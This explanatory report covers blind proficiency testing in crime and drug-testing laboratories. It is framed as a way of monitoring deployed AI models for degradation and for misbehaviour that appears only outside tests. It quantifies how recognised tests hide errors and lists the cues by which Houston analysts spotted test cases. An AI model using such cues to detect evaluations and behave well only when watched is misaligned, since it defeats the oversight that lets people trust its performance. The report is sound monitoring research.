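# Covert proficiency testing as ongoing monitoring of deployed AI systems

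## How blind test cases differ from announced tests, and how many are needed

Covert proficiency testing measures how often a person, laboratory or machine makes mistakes. A tester makes up a case with a known answer and slips it into the ordinary work without telling whoever will handle it. The tester then compares the response with the known answer, and can calculate an error rate after enough cases. Drug-testing laboratories, some crime laboratories and airport security services use this method.

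AI models pose a similar measurement problem. A company tests a model before releasing it, often on questions that the model can recognise as a test. After release, the model answers real requests, most of which have no recorded correct answer. Degradation, a fall in answer quality from any cause, can then go unnoticed. So can context-dependent misbehaviour, which is bad behaviour that appears in some circumstances, such as real use, but not in others, such as tests. Hidden tests might catch both, but much of the practical experience with them comes from laboratories, where the method is easiest to explain.

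### Open tests and blind test cases

A proficiency test is a recurring check on people who already do the job, using samples whose correct answers are known (the ground truth). This definition comes from *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers that advised the White House. The report distinguishes proficiency tests from the competency test that an analyst takes before starting casework.

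Most proficiency tests are open, meaning the person tested knows, or can easily tell, that it is a test. Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019), in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, describe a typical one for American fingerprint examiners. The company Collaborative Testing Services gives 300 to 500 participants the same eleven or twelve problems. In each, participants see a latent print, the kind found at a crime scene, and must decide which of four known people left it, if any.

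In a blind test, the examiner receives the same comparison as evidence in a case, with a police request and the usual paperwork. The examiner writes an ordinary report and learns only afterwards that the case was a test (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020, *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories*). PCAST gives the example of the Transportation Security Administration, which sends luggage containing weapons and explosives through American airport checkpoints to see how often its screeners find them.

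Blind test cases are much harder to make than open ones. The maker has to be certain of the ground truth, which usually means producing the evidence. A laboratory can buy toxicology samples of known content, but its staff have to make fingerprint or firearms evidence themselves.

The case must also look real to examiners who handle real cases every day. The National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the Department of Justice, wanted research samples to be indistinguishable from everything else in the laboratory. According to Mejia and colleagues, examiners know which drugs tend to come from which neighbourhoods and which police officers make only large busts, so an implausible submission form can reveal a test even if the evidence is perfect.

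An outside police agency has to submit each blind case through the laboratory's normal intake, and the officers involved must not reveal the test to laboratory staff, whom they may know well. A laboratory that serves a single police department needs one partner agency, but the Allegheny County laboratory in Pittsburgh handles evidence for more than 100 agencies. Someone also has to track the case so that the laboratory does not release the result as a real finding.

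Whoever inserts the cases should be independent of those tested. PCAST wanted all proficiency testing to be overseen by a disinterested third party, with no institutional or financial reason to skew the results. It had some reason to worry, because the president of Collaborative Testing Services had told a federal meeting in 2015 that "Easy tests are favored by the community." Independence is hard to combine with realism, because examiners know best what a real case looks like, and an examiner who helps to prepare a case may give it away. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a compromise at the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, where the quality division makes and submits the cases.

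### Why open tests overstate accuracy

Open tests are useful because an outside vendor scores every laboratory in the same way, which makes comparison possible, and because accreditation requires regular proficiency testing. However, they probably overstate laboratories' everyday accuracy.

Announced tests are easy. Vendors design them to check basic competence, and Luby and colleagues note that the vast majority of participants score 100%. People who are not forensic examiners can also take the tests, and the answers alone are usually not enough to tell them apart from the experts. Mejia and colleagues cite research that found the prints in recent tests were of higher quality than those in casework.

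People also take more care when they know someone is watching, which is called the Hawthorne effect. Fingerprint examiners report spending extra time on proficiency tests. Luby and colleagues add that because nobody supervises the test, an answer may be the consensus of several examiners. Direct comparisons of the two kinds of test provide the best evidence that this affects results. Mejia and colleagues describe one from 2001, in which two large state laboratories measuring lead in blood made more errors on blind samples than on declared ones.

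Open tests also skip part of the work. *Blind testing in firearms*, which gives preliminary results from a blind programme, notes that they do not mimic casework in packaging, paperwork or distribution. In those parts of the work, laboratory staff may swap or mislabel samples, miscalibrate equipment or record a result against the wrong case. For DNA analysis, PCAST judged that such technical and human failures may be hundreds of times more common than coincidental matches. A test that starts by giving the examiner a clean pair of images cannot detect most of these failures.

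In the extreme case of deliberate misconduct, an examiner who invents results to save time has every reason to do an announced test properly. Mejia and colleagues count blind testing among the few methods that can expose such an examiner.

None of this establishes how large the bias is. PCAST said only that open tests are "likely to overestimate" accuracy, and it wanted juries to be told about that limitation.

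Official advice has favoured blind testing since 2009, when the National Academy of Sciences' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* said that proficiency testing should include blind tests "in appropriate circumstances". But the report's numbered recommendations on proficiency testing, certification and quality control do not mention blind tests. Cost may have been one reason. A Department of Justice panel had designed blind DNA tests and estimated that giving each laboratory one test would cost $500,000 to $1 million a year.

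In 2016, PCAST went further. It wanted crime laboratories to pursue blind testing vigorously and expected wide use within five years, at least in large laboratories. It told the FBI to start routine blind testing in its own laboratory within four years. But it did not ask for a general requirement because, it said, nobody had yet designed and evaluated the procedures.

The expectation seems to have been too hopeful. *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020* (Brooks, 2023) reports a government census in which 11% of American crime laboratories used blind tests. Mejia and colleagues give 10% for both 2009 and 2014, and more than 20% for 2002. Among laboratories with 100 or more employees, the ones PCAST had in mind, the 2020 figure was about 8%, though it is based on only a few laboratories.

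### Grading real work afterwards

Laboratories also check completed work on real cases, which is different from blind testing but easily confused with it. In random case reanalysis, a second examiner reworks a finished case. In a technical review, a qualified colleague checks whether the notes and report support the conclusion. In blind verification, the second examiner does not know what the first one decided. These checks are easier to arrange than blind test cases, and they avoid the problem of making test cases realistic. In the 2020 census, 32% of laboratories used random reanalysis and 78% reviewed all of their casework, while 98% used announced tests.

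These checks lack ground truth. They measure whether two people agree, and two examiners with the same training and the same poor method can agree on a wrong answer. A company has the same problem when it uses a second AI model to grade a sample of its chatbot's real conversations. The grades may be useful, but they aren't based on known correct answers, and the second model may make the same mistakes as the chatbot.

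Relying on complaints is even worse. PCAST reports that a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, based on 11 million identifications over 11 years and one known mistake. That rate is correct only if the bureau learned of every mistake it made.

### What a given number of cases can show

An error rate is the share of cases answered wrongly. False positives (finding a match or a drug that is not there) and false negatives (missing one that is) need separate counts, because each can occur only in some of the cases. If 50 of 100 blind samples contain no drug, the laboratory had 50 chances to make a false positive, so 50 is the number to use for false positives in the formulas below.

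Examiners may also answer "inconclusive" when the evidence does not allow a decision either way, and how these answers are counted can greatly change the false positive rate. PCAST gives an extreme example in which 1,000 tests produce 990 inconclusive answers, 10 false positives and no correct answers. The false positive rate is 1% if the inconclusive answers are included in the total and 100% if they are left out.

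Suppose now that a laboratory handles n blind cases and makes no errors. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 100 cases and no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. With 25 cases, PCAST calculates that it could be as high as roughly 1 in 9. After a perfect score on a twelve-problem fingerprint test, it could be as high as 22%, and the rate in ordinary work could be higher still because the test problems are easy and examinees take extra care.

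Noticing a change takes more cases than one might guess. Say a system has been right 95% of the time and falls to 90%, so that its errors double. The tester wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (a one-sided 5% test) and an 80% chance of raising the alarm if the fall is real (80% power). The usual approximation for the number of cases is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / 0.05]² ≈ 150

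In 150 cases, the old system would make seven or eight errors on average and the worse one 15. The actual counts vary enough around these averages to overlap, so fewer cases would not be enough. The approximation slightly overstates the chance of catching the fall, which is about 75% when calculated exactly with an alarm set at 13 errors. A laboratory that inserts ten cases a month would need 15 months to collect the 150, and would be working at the lower standard throughout. Smaller changes require far more cases, with a fall from 95% to 93% taking about 820.

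The calculation also assumes that the old 95% is known. If the tester has to estimate it from blind cases too, the number needed rises to roughly 340 cases before the change and another 340 after it.

Rare failures are even harder to detect. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in n cases is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n, which reaches 95% at about 30,000 cases, as the 3/n rule implies. The 150 cases that are enough to detect a doubling of ordinary errors have only a 1.5% chance of including one such failure. A crime laboratory could not run 30,000 blind cases, but that is a modest number of requests for a chatbot. Testers would still need to write that many realistic requests and know how to mark the answers.

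### When some of the tests are recognised

All of these figures suppose that the tests stay hidden. The share of blind test cases that the tested person or system recognises as tests is the discovery rate, d. If those tested answer every recognised case perfectly and make errors in the others at their true rate e, then

measured error rate = e × (1 − d)

If examiners recognise half the tests and answer those perfectly, which is the worst case, a true error rate of 4% is measured as 2%. An examiner who recognises a test but works as usual does not bias the measurement. The tester usually cannot tell which of these happened, and examiners who recognise a test may not report it, so the known discovery rate is a minimum.

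Recognition also weakens every statement about sample size, because a recognised case that always gets a perfect answer carries no information about ordinary work.

| Aim of the testing | Cases needed, none recognised | Cases needed, half recognised and answered perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the error rate is below about 3% (no errors seen) | 100 | 200 |
| Notice a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% | 150 | 310 |
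| Have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases | 30,000 | 60,000 |

At a discovery rate of 100% the measured error rate is zero, and no number of cases helps.

### What the formulas take for granted

The formulas treat each case as a separate draw, but real errors cluster. A badly trained examiner gets many similar cases wrong, and a miscalibrated instrument spoils a whole batch. Luby and colleagues warn that for this reason the raw number of answers in error-rate studies makes the results look more certain than they are. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per examiner and r is the correlation between one examiner's results. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 150 cases, split evenly among ten examiners, to the equivalent of about 62 independent ones.

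The other condition is that the cases and the people who handle them resemble those in real work. Research on forensic error rates often uses unrepresentative examiners. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, examined studies in which researchers give examiners evidence of known origin and record only their conclusions. Every such study they knew of relied on volunteers. They checked 60 firearms experts who had appeared in court cases against two of one prominent study's entry conditions, and only 38% met both. They also found signs that the examiners who made the most errors left the most questions unanswered, which would lower the published error rates. Blind testing largely avoids both problems, because examiners who don't know about a test can't volunteer for it or skip it.

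The choice of cases remains a weak point because someone has to invent them. PCAST gives the example of an analyst who passes a test on DNA from a single person, which is little evidence that the analyst can interpret mixtures of several people's DNA. The problem is worse for rare failures. The figure of 30,000 holds only if the conditions that trigger the failure are as common in the invented cases as in real work, and a tester who does not yet know those conditions cannot ensure this. If the conditions never occur in the invented cases, adding more cases will not reveal the failure.

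## Blind samples in drug-testing laboratories

Blind test cases are easier to make with urine than with fingerprints or bullets, because urine samples look much the same and don't need a believable crime story. A technician adds a known amount of a drug to clean urine, or adds nothing, and someone sends the bottle to the laboratory under an invented name. American health officials were already sending out such samples in the 1970s, so drug testing offers an early comparison of open and blind results. It also includes a case where a government department ended a blind programme that had found no false positives.

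### The same laboratories tested both ways

A national study in 1977 gave laboratories one set of declared samples and another that resembled routine submissions. Hundl and colleagues report that the results suggested both false negatives and false positives were more frequent on the disguised set. A laboratory that demanded stronger evidence before reporting a drug would produce more false negatives but fewer false positives, so an increase in both would mean that the testing itself was less accurate.

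A study by the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, drew more attention. It used data from 1973 to 1981 on laboratories that screened urine for federally funded drug treatment programmes. Every three months the CDC sent each participating laboratory ten declared samples. The pass mark was 80%, and some laboratories could not stay above it even though they knew they were being tested. The CDC also sent the same samples to a limited number of selected laboratories through treatment clinics, as if they were patients' urine. Some of these laboratories did worse on the disguised samples than on the declared ones. CDC scientists Hansen, Caudill and Boone published the results in the medical journal JAMA in 1985 and called them a "crisis in drug testing".

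Robert Willette summarises the study in a chapter of Hawks and Chiang's *Urine Testing for Drugs of Abuse* (1986), a handbook from the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA). He does not say how large the drop was. He had a commercial interest in the subject as president of Duo Research, a consulting firm that sold blind testing to government and business.

A laboratory can see from a poor score that something is wrong, but not what. *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes how CDC staff followed up on bad results in the agency's mailed programme. They visited the laboratories and went through their procedures with carefully checked samples until they found the source of the errors.

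Osterloh and Becker (1990), two San Francisco physicians, objected to the use of such results as evidence about workplace testing. In *Chemical Dependency and Drug Testing in the Workplace*, they pointed out that methadone clinics and employers differ in the drugs they look for, the drug concentrations, the share of people using drugs and the laboratory methods. By 1990, federal guidelines limited workplace testing to five classes of drug and required two methods to agree before a laboratory reported a positive. The first is an immunoassay, in which antibodies react to a drug's chemical structure. A decongestant can trigger a false positive for amphetamines. The second, gas chromatography–mass spectrometry, separates the chemicals in the urine and identifies each one, which corrects most such errors.

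This is a good reason not to apply the clinic laboratories' error rates to employers' laboratories. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the gap between open and blind results, because the laboratories had the same equipment for both. In one respect, employers' laboratories have the harder task, because workers' urine usually contains less of a drug than that of methadone patients.

Newer studies were more encouraging. In *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) sent 50 commercial laboratories open and blind samples with drug concentrations comparable to those from casual use. Osterloh and Becker cite this pilot study as evidence that laboratories using the two-step method have very low false-positive rates. But the laboratories had volunteered, so they may have been better than average.

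### How to make a convincing sample

According to Willette's chapter, urine from people who have taken a known drug would make the most realistic samples, but experiments showed that it varies a lot in how well it keeps. Most programmes therefore prefer to add pure drugs to drug-free urine.

Preparing blind samples by adding drugs to drug-free urine has its own problems. The body converts part of any morphine into another compound, so a realistic sample needs both. Thin-layer chromatography, an older laboratory method, will not identify methadone properly unless the sample contains at least two of the drug's breakdown products. Drug-free urine is also difficult to collect in bulk. Some programmes, including the military's, mixed it with a synthetic liquid that could interfere with the analysis and that technicians might recognise.

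If a laboratory misses a drug in a blind sample, it may not be at fault, because the drug may have decayed in storage or the maker may have prepared the sample badly. A drug-free sample has no drug in it to decay, so a laboratory that reports a drug there is much more likely to be at fault.

### What the early programmes required

Workplace testing grew quickly in the 1980s. Sales of the two leading tests and their supplies rose from $25 million in 1980 to $73 million in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Private laboratories generally did not have to meet a set standard of accuracy. Of the three state programmes that Willette describes, only California's was blind, and it covered only laboratories working for methadone clinics.

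The armed forces were much stricter. Each week the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology had field units submit 24 drug-free samples and 12 containing drugs. Staff in the units poured them into ordinary bottles and sent them with their own specimens, under social security numbers that the institute supplied. A laboratory had to get 90% of the positive samples right and could not report any false positives. If it reported one, it had to stop reporting results and retest every positive from the two weeks before and the two weeks after.

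According to Willette, the military laboratories had gone three years without a false positive on a quality control sample. If the 24 drug-free samples a week were the total for all the laboratories, they tested about 3,700 in that time, and the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the false positive rate at 0.08%. The laboratories handled more than 200,000 specimens a month, so at that rate they would have produced about 160 false positives a month. Nothing suggests that they did, but the blind samples were too few to rule it out.

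The civilian rules date from April 1988, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published guidelines for testing federal employees. Osterloh and Becker describe the early requirements. In the first quarter of a contract, half of the specimens an agency sent to its laboratory had to be blind samples, about 80% of them drug-free. After that the share fell to 10%. The higher initial share gave an agency a chance to identify a bad laboratory before relying on it for long. The agency paid for preparing and testing the blind samples. Any false positive put the laboratory's certification in question and meant reanalysing earlier specimens from the contract. More than 50 of the first 100 laboratories to apply for certification dropped out because of the strict requirements, which included a week-long inspection.

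False positives are a greater concern when few workers use the drug being tested for. Osterloh and Becker give the example of phencyclidine (PCP). Suppose that one worker in 1,000 has taken it, and that the test wrongly detects it in one drug-free specimen in 1,000. Testing 1,000 workers will then produce about one true positive and one false positive, so about half of the workers reported for PCP will not have taken it. If 100 of the 1,000 had used marijuana, the same false positive rate would make only about 1% of the marijuana positives wrong.

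By the 3/n rule, an agency needs about 3,000 drug-free samples tested without an error to show that the false positive rate is below one in 1,000. An agency sending 1,000 specimens a quarter would submit 400 drug-free blind samples in its first quarter and about 80 in each later one, so it would take more than eight years to reach 3,000. Agencies could learn much more by pooling their results.

The Department of Transportation based its own rules, which cover workers such as pilots and lorry drivers, on the HHS guidelines. It required employers and the companies that manage their testing to send blind specimens with the standard federal form and a fictitious donor's name.

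| Programme | Who sent the blind samples | How many | After a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces, 1986 | Field units | 36 a week, 24 of them drug-free | Laboratory stops reporting and retests four weeks of positives |
| Federal agencies, about 1990 | The agency | 50% of specimens in the first quarter, then 10% | Certification in question, earlier specimens reanalysed |
| Transportation employers, until the end of 2017 | Employers and their testing administrators | 3% of specimens, later 1% | Report to the Department of Transportation |

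### The Department of Transportation ends its requirement

In January 2017 the Department proposed to drop blind specimens altogether. The final rule, published in the Federal Register (2017) on 13 November, took effect on 1 January 2018. The Department wanted to save employers money and paperwork, and it said that blind specimens had revealed no false positives in more than 25 years. It also cited other safeguards. The National Laboratory Certification Program, run by HHS, inspects laboratories twice a year and sends them proficiency tests every quarter. A worker who disputes a positive result can also have the split specimen, a second portion of the same urine, tested.

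Of the 25 comments on the proposal, 15 supported it and 10 opposed it. Support came mainly from employers' groups and testing industry associations. The opponents included trade unions and some organisations connected with laboratories. Manufacturers of blind specimens, who stood to lose sales, also commented.

Some opponents noted that the Department had presented no information about false negatives, which let drug users keep working in safety-sensitive jobs. Others compared blind specimens to random drug tests of employees, because a laboratory that might receive one at any time has a reason to stay careful. Some also worried that future budget cuts could weaken HHS's oversight. The same rule added four opioids, including oxycodone and hydrocodone, to the drugs that laboratories had to test for, which made it seem a bad time to stop checking for mistakes.

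The Department called the concerns about false negatives and deterrence speculative, because no laboratory or manufacturer had supplied data showing false negatives. It said any false negatives might be caused by badly made samples or by employers using samples after their expiry date. It thought laboratories were unlikely to relax their standards while HHS was inspecting them and their business depended on accuracy. It did not respond to the point about the new opioids.

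The repeal applied only to the Department's rules. Federal agencies that test their own staff follow HHS's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2023). This revision of the urine guidelines took effect on 1 February 2024.

### What 25 years without a false positive can show

The Department did not say how many blind specimens employers had sent, but the share is enough for a rough calculation. Let N be the number of drug-free specimens that laboratories received, and b the fraction of them that were blind. With bN blind specimens and no false positives, the 3/n rule limits the false positive rate to about 3/(bN). Multiplying by N gives the largest plausible number of false positives in the whole programme:

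N × 3/(bN) = 3/b

N cancels out, so at a blind share of 1% the limit is about 300 false positives over the entire period, however many people were tested. That is very few for a national programme lasting 25 years, so the Department had a better case on this point than its count of zero alone suggests.

But the calculation assumes that employers sent the full share of blind specimens and reported any false positives, and that laboratories treated the specimens as real. One employers' association said that the requirement affected only the largest companies in its industry. If the real share across all specimens was 0.2%, the limit rises to 1,500.

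The blind specimens must also have been as hard to test as real ones, which is doubtful. Workers take cold remedies, and many decongestants trigger a positive result on the first-stage test for amphetamines. A laboratory that did the second test inadequately could wrongly report such a worker as positive, yet still do well on samples of clean urine. A programme could check for this by adding decongestants to some of its drug-free samples, and drugs to other samples at concentrations just above the reporting limit.

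A good record over 25 years is weak evidence of how quickly the programme would have noticed a new problem. With 1% of drug-free specimens blind, a laboratory that began producing false positives would wrongly report about 99 real people for each blind specimen it got wrong. At the earlier share of 3%, the figure would be about 32. The Department said that the cut from 3% to 1% had no known ill effects, but the cut also made ill effects harder to detect. The 25 years of tests for other drugs also could not show how well laboratories would detect the four new opioids.

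Neither side had figures on false negatives. The Department blamed its critics for this, but it could have asked the employers, who had sent the samples to compare the results with the known contents and so must have seen any misses. The Department was right that an expired sample can look like a laboratory error, but a reference laboratory could usually tell which it was by testing another bottle from the same batch.

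The safeguards that remain are also weaker for false negatives. A worker who wrongly tests positive has good reason to ask for a test of the split specimen, but a drug user who wrongly tests negative is unlikely to report the error. Only inspections and the certification programme's own proficiency tests are left to catch false negatives, and laboratories can take extra care with any test they recognise.

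Some failures happen before a specimen reaches the laboratory. HMP Global Learning Network's *A warning signal about tests' integrity* reports that undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found flaws at collection sites in the Department's testing programme. Hawks and Chiang's handbook lists ways to cheat at this stage, such as diluting the urine with toilet water or adding table salt. An investigator posing as a worker can reveal a careless collector, which a blind specimen cannot do because it arrives already bottled.

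### Whether the tests kept the laboratories careful

The blind specimens may also partly explain why laboratories were accurate. A technician who knows that any bottle might be a test has a reason to treat every bottle as one. A laboratory that was careful because of this deterrence would have the same clean record as one that needed no monitoring, but its record might get worse once the programme ended.

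The evidence for deterrence is indirect, and none of it measures what happened in the Department's programme. The studies from the 1970s showed that laboratories could do better when they knew they were being tested, so the prospect of blind tests could improve their routine work. Willette considered blind testing the best way to keep laboratories at their maximum performance, though he sold the service. Hundl and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that blind testing cuts error rates by as much as 46%, depending on how biased the examiner is and what penalties apply.

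The Department answered that laboratories have to be accurate to stay in business. This incentive works best for errors that customers can see. An employer is likely to hear about a false positive from the worker, but it has almost no way of noticing a false negative without sending samples of its own. The laboratories in the CDC study had customers too, and some still did worse on the blind samples.

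Deterrence may need far fewer samples than measurement does. If the military's 36 samples a week were the total for all its laboratories, they made up less than 0.1% of the specimens. That was too few to detect a rare error quickly, but one false positive could stop a laboratory from reporting results, and its managers knew this. For a deployed AI model, such a penalty would mainly affect the company that runs it.

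To separate deterrence from competence, the Department could have ended the requirement for a random half of the laboratories, told them so, and kept sending a few hidden samples to every laboratory. A fall in accuracy only among the laboratories told of the change would have been good evidence of deterrence. The experiment would have required misleading those laboratories for a while and sending enough samples to detect the fall. Instead, the Department ended the requirement for every laboratory on the same day, and so lost the employers' blind results that might have shown whether accuracy fell afterwards.

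## How the Houston Forensic Science Center hides test cases in its casework

In September 2015, about two years before the Department of Transportation abandoned blind specimens, the Houston Forensic Science Center added four blind specimens to the casework of its toxicology section. The laboratory, which the city had set up as an independent corporation, had taken over forensic work from the police 17 months earlier. That December the Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) announced that it wanted blind testing in every discipline, and by the end of 2018 it was sending blind cases to six of its seven sections. Unlike the urine programmes, which had to fake only one kind of evidence, Houston has had to fake blood, street drugs, fingerprints, bullets, DNA and mobile phones.

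Almost all the published detail comes from the laboratory. Its president, Peter Stout, co-wrote the main account (Hundl and colleagues). The law review article *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* (Thompson and Cásarez, 2020) relies mainly on interviews with the laboratory's managers.

### One blood-alcohol case

The Quality Division prepares the test case. It reports directly to senior management and is separate from the sections it tests. It buys tubes of human blood from a vendor that adds a known amount of alcohol and certifies the concentration. The tubes have the same grey tops as the ones the Houston police use. Someone in the division writes down the concentration, peels off the vendor's label and puts the tubes in the standard kit for drink-driving arrests.

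The division then invents a suspect. It takes a name and date of birth from a website that generates fake ones, picks a Houston street address from an online map and makes up a driver's licence number in the Texas format. The offence is driving while intoxicated, because most of the laboratory's blood samples come from such arrests. A real form is filled in by both the officer and the person who drew the blood, so whoever fills in the fake one has to make the handwriting look like two people's.

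The division reserves a genuine case number in the police records system close to the date of the supposed offence, because numbers run in sequence and an analyst can tell from them roughly how old a case is. Staff then take the kit to the police property room and attach a police barcode. Under a standing agreement, blood kits go from there to the laboratory the same day.

Most other kinds of evidence stay in the property room until a police officer asks for an analysis, and the analyst can see which officer asked. Several officers have agreed to let the division submit requests in their names. The division tells them each time, so they don't give the test away if an analyst contacts them with a question.

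Case managers collect the kit, label the tubes and put them in a rack of thirty. The analyst sees a barcode and the type of offence, measures the alcohol and reports the result. The Quality Division then grades it. If x is the reported concentration, U its measurement uncertainty and T the vendor's target, the result is satisfactory when

x − U ≤ T ≤ x + U

If the target is 0.150 grams per 100 millilitres and the laboratory reports 0.145 with an uncertainty of 0.006, the result passes because 0.150 lies between 0.139 and 0.151. A larger stated uncertainty makes the rule easier to satisfy.

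Until late 2015, toxicology analysts could read the whole police file. The laboratory created the case managers' division mainly to prevent bias, since an examiner who knows that a suspect has confessed may be more likely to find a match. The division also made test cases easier to fake, because an analyst who cannot open the offence report won't notice that there isn't one. Thompson and Cásarez consider such a division a practical necessity for blind testing.

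The blind tubes have had at least one unplanned use. In 2016 a refrigerator holding 529 toxicology samples broke down, leaving them at room temperature for almost four hours. Sixteen were blind cases, and their alcohol content had not changed, which was good evidence that the real samples were still usable.

### Fingerprints, firearms and drugs

For fingerprints, the laboratory has to supply both the evidence and the person who left it. Five staff volunteers each give a full set of prints, and the Harris County Sheriff's Office lets the laboratory enter them in the regional fingerprint database under invented names. Someone wipes clean an object a criminal might have touched, such as a drinks can or a crowbar, and a volunteer then handles it. An analyst develops the prints, and an examiner searches for them in the database, where the correct match is the volunteer's alias. Once the examiners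 have finished the cases from one set of volunteers, the laboratory replaces all five.

The ground truth is less certain here than with blood, because the volunteer may have touched the crowbar without leaving a usable print. If no usable print appears, the case still counts as satisfactory as long as the analyst used the right techniques in the right order. If the database search does not find the volunteer, a manager checks the list of candidates the computer returned. The case passes if the volunteer's alias was not on the list, since the examiner had no chance to pick it.

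The Quality Division does not know enough about firearms to fool the examiners, so the manager of the firearms section makes those test cases, with help from an employee who does no comparisons. They often fire two guns of the same make and model, submit one of them and ask which bullets or cartridge cases came from it. Bullets fired into a water tank look cleaner than bullets that have hit concrete or a body, so the two have also fired into other materials, including a cow's liver, to get more realistic damage.

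The firearms manager inspects the marks and leaves out samples that look too easy or too hard. Dutch researchers who ran a similar programme skipped this step because it can skew the test's difficulty. The manager also decides the expected answer and reviews the examiners' results, so the firearms cases are much less independent of the section than the blood cases.

The drug cases have a related weakness. The division at first bought pure drugs and later obtained drugs that the police were about to destroy. Nobody certifies the contents of the police drugs, so the section's supervisors analyse them before submission. The test then compares the laboratory's result with its own earlier result, and the same fault in its methods could affect both. Second-hand phones raise the same problem, because managers have to examine the contents first. For a new phone, staff ask people they know to call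 and text it until it has a plausible history.

### Keeping invented evidence out of real investigations

Crime laboratories search national databases, and a fake sample in one of them could mislead a real investigation. The volunteers' fingerprints are already in the state and federal databases under their real names, because the laboratory registers all its staff. The laboratory therefore limits blind fingerprint cases to property crimes and other non-violent offences, for which examiners search only the local database, so these cases cannot imitate murders.

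DNA analysts check every unknown profile against an internal list of staff and purchased samples before it can go into CODIS, the national DNA database. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Quarterly Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that the laboratory accidentally uploaded two blind profiles despite this check and reported itself. The commission took no further action, citing the laboratory's analysis of the cause and its corrections. When the check works, it keeps test profiles out of CODIS, so the blind tests don't cover the database search.

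Houston police officers scan every cartridge case into a national database, the National Integrated Ballistic Information Network. Test cartridge cases go in too, because an examiner would notice a missing entry. The firearms manager therefore uses only guns with no history in the network, so that the fake evidence cannot match an earlier crime. It could still match a later crime if somebody used the same gun.

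### How many cases, and who gets them

By 2018 the laboratory aimed to give each section enough blind cases each month to equal 5% of its average monthly number of completed cases in the previous year. Hundl and colleagues describe this target as a compromise between limiting the burden on analysts and collecting enough cases to calculate error rates later.

The target was 71 cases a month, spread unevenly. Seized drugs got 30 and toxicology 14, while firearms got one, plus one blind verification. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% takes about 150 cases, as calculated earlier. Toxicology would reach that number in 11 months and firearms in more than 12 years.

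In most sections, blind cases go to analysts at random. One exception is fingerprint comparison, where managers assign most blind cases so that an examiner does not see the same alias twice. To do that, they have to know which cases are blind. Sometimes the Quality Division doesn't tell them, and the cases are assigned at random. In the seized drugs section, supervisors give similar blind cases to analysts who don't sit next to each other.

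### How analysts spotted the tests

By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 blind cases and recognised 51 of them, or 5.7%, as tests. The 901 include 40 blind verifications by firearms examiners, who knew they were taking part in blind verification. Without these 40, the share recognised was 5.9%.

| Section | Blind cases completed | Recognised | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
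| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 1% |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Phones, computers, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |

These rates are low enough to have little effect on the measured error rate. Even if analysts answered every recognised case perfectly, a discovery rate of 5.9% would only make a true error rate of 4% look like 3.8%. But the smaller sections have had too few test cases for a reliable estimate of their discovery rates. DNA analysts recognised none of their 16, but their true discovery rate could still be as high as 17%.

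In toxicology, the handwriting on the forms was too neat to pass for a police officer's, so the Quality Division began to write more messily or with their non-dominant hand. Another time, several blind kits with almost consecutive case numbers and similar alcohol concentrations ended up in the same batch. To make the tests harder for analysts to spot, the division now spreads its submissions over more days. It also tells the case managers, who are not analysts, which tubes are blind so that they put only one in each rack.

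Seized drugs accounted for 31 of the 51 discoveries. Two analysts working near each other once tested portions of the same sample at the same time and saw that their infrared spectra were almost identical, so supervisors now separate such cases. The pure drugs the division bought also looked nothing like Houston street drugs. Mixing them with other substances helped, but drugs from the police worked better.

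A firearms examiner identified a test after recognising a gun from the laboratory's reference collection of about 1,000 weapons, and the section now gets most of its test guns elsewhere. Another examiner correctly suspected a test, saying that the gun "smelled familiar", although according to Hundl and colleagues she had never examined it. A fingerprint analyst noticed that nobody would hold a crowbar the way the prints suggested. The only test discovered in fingerprint comparison was identified from the item's custody record, which listed the Quality Division.

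Many of these test cases were too tidy, so the division had to copy the mistakes police officers make when packaging and labelling evidence. Hundl and colleagues concluded from this that such mistakes happen far too often in real cases.

### A gift card for a right guess

The laboratory learned all this by rewarding analysts for spotting tests. Under a standing bet with Stout, an analyst who correctly identifies a blind case gets a $10 Starbucks card, and one who is wrong owes him a dollar. Analysts must also give their reasons, which the Quality Division uses to improve later test cases.

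The odds are well chosen because, on average, analysts gain by reporting even a weak suspicion but lose by guessing at random. A correct report wins $10 and a wrong one loses $1. If p is the chance that a case is a test, reporting it pays when 10p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If 5% of cases are blind tests, an analyst who reports cases at random loses an average of 45 cents per report.

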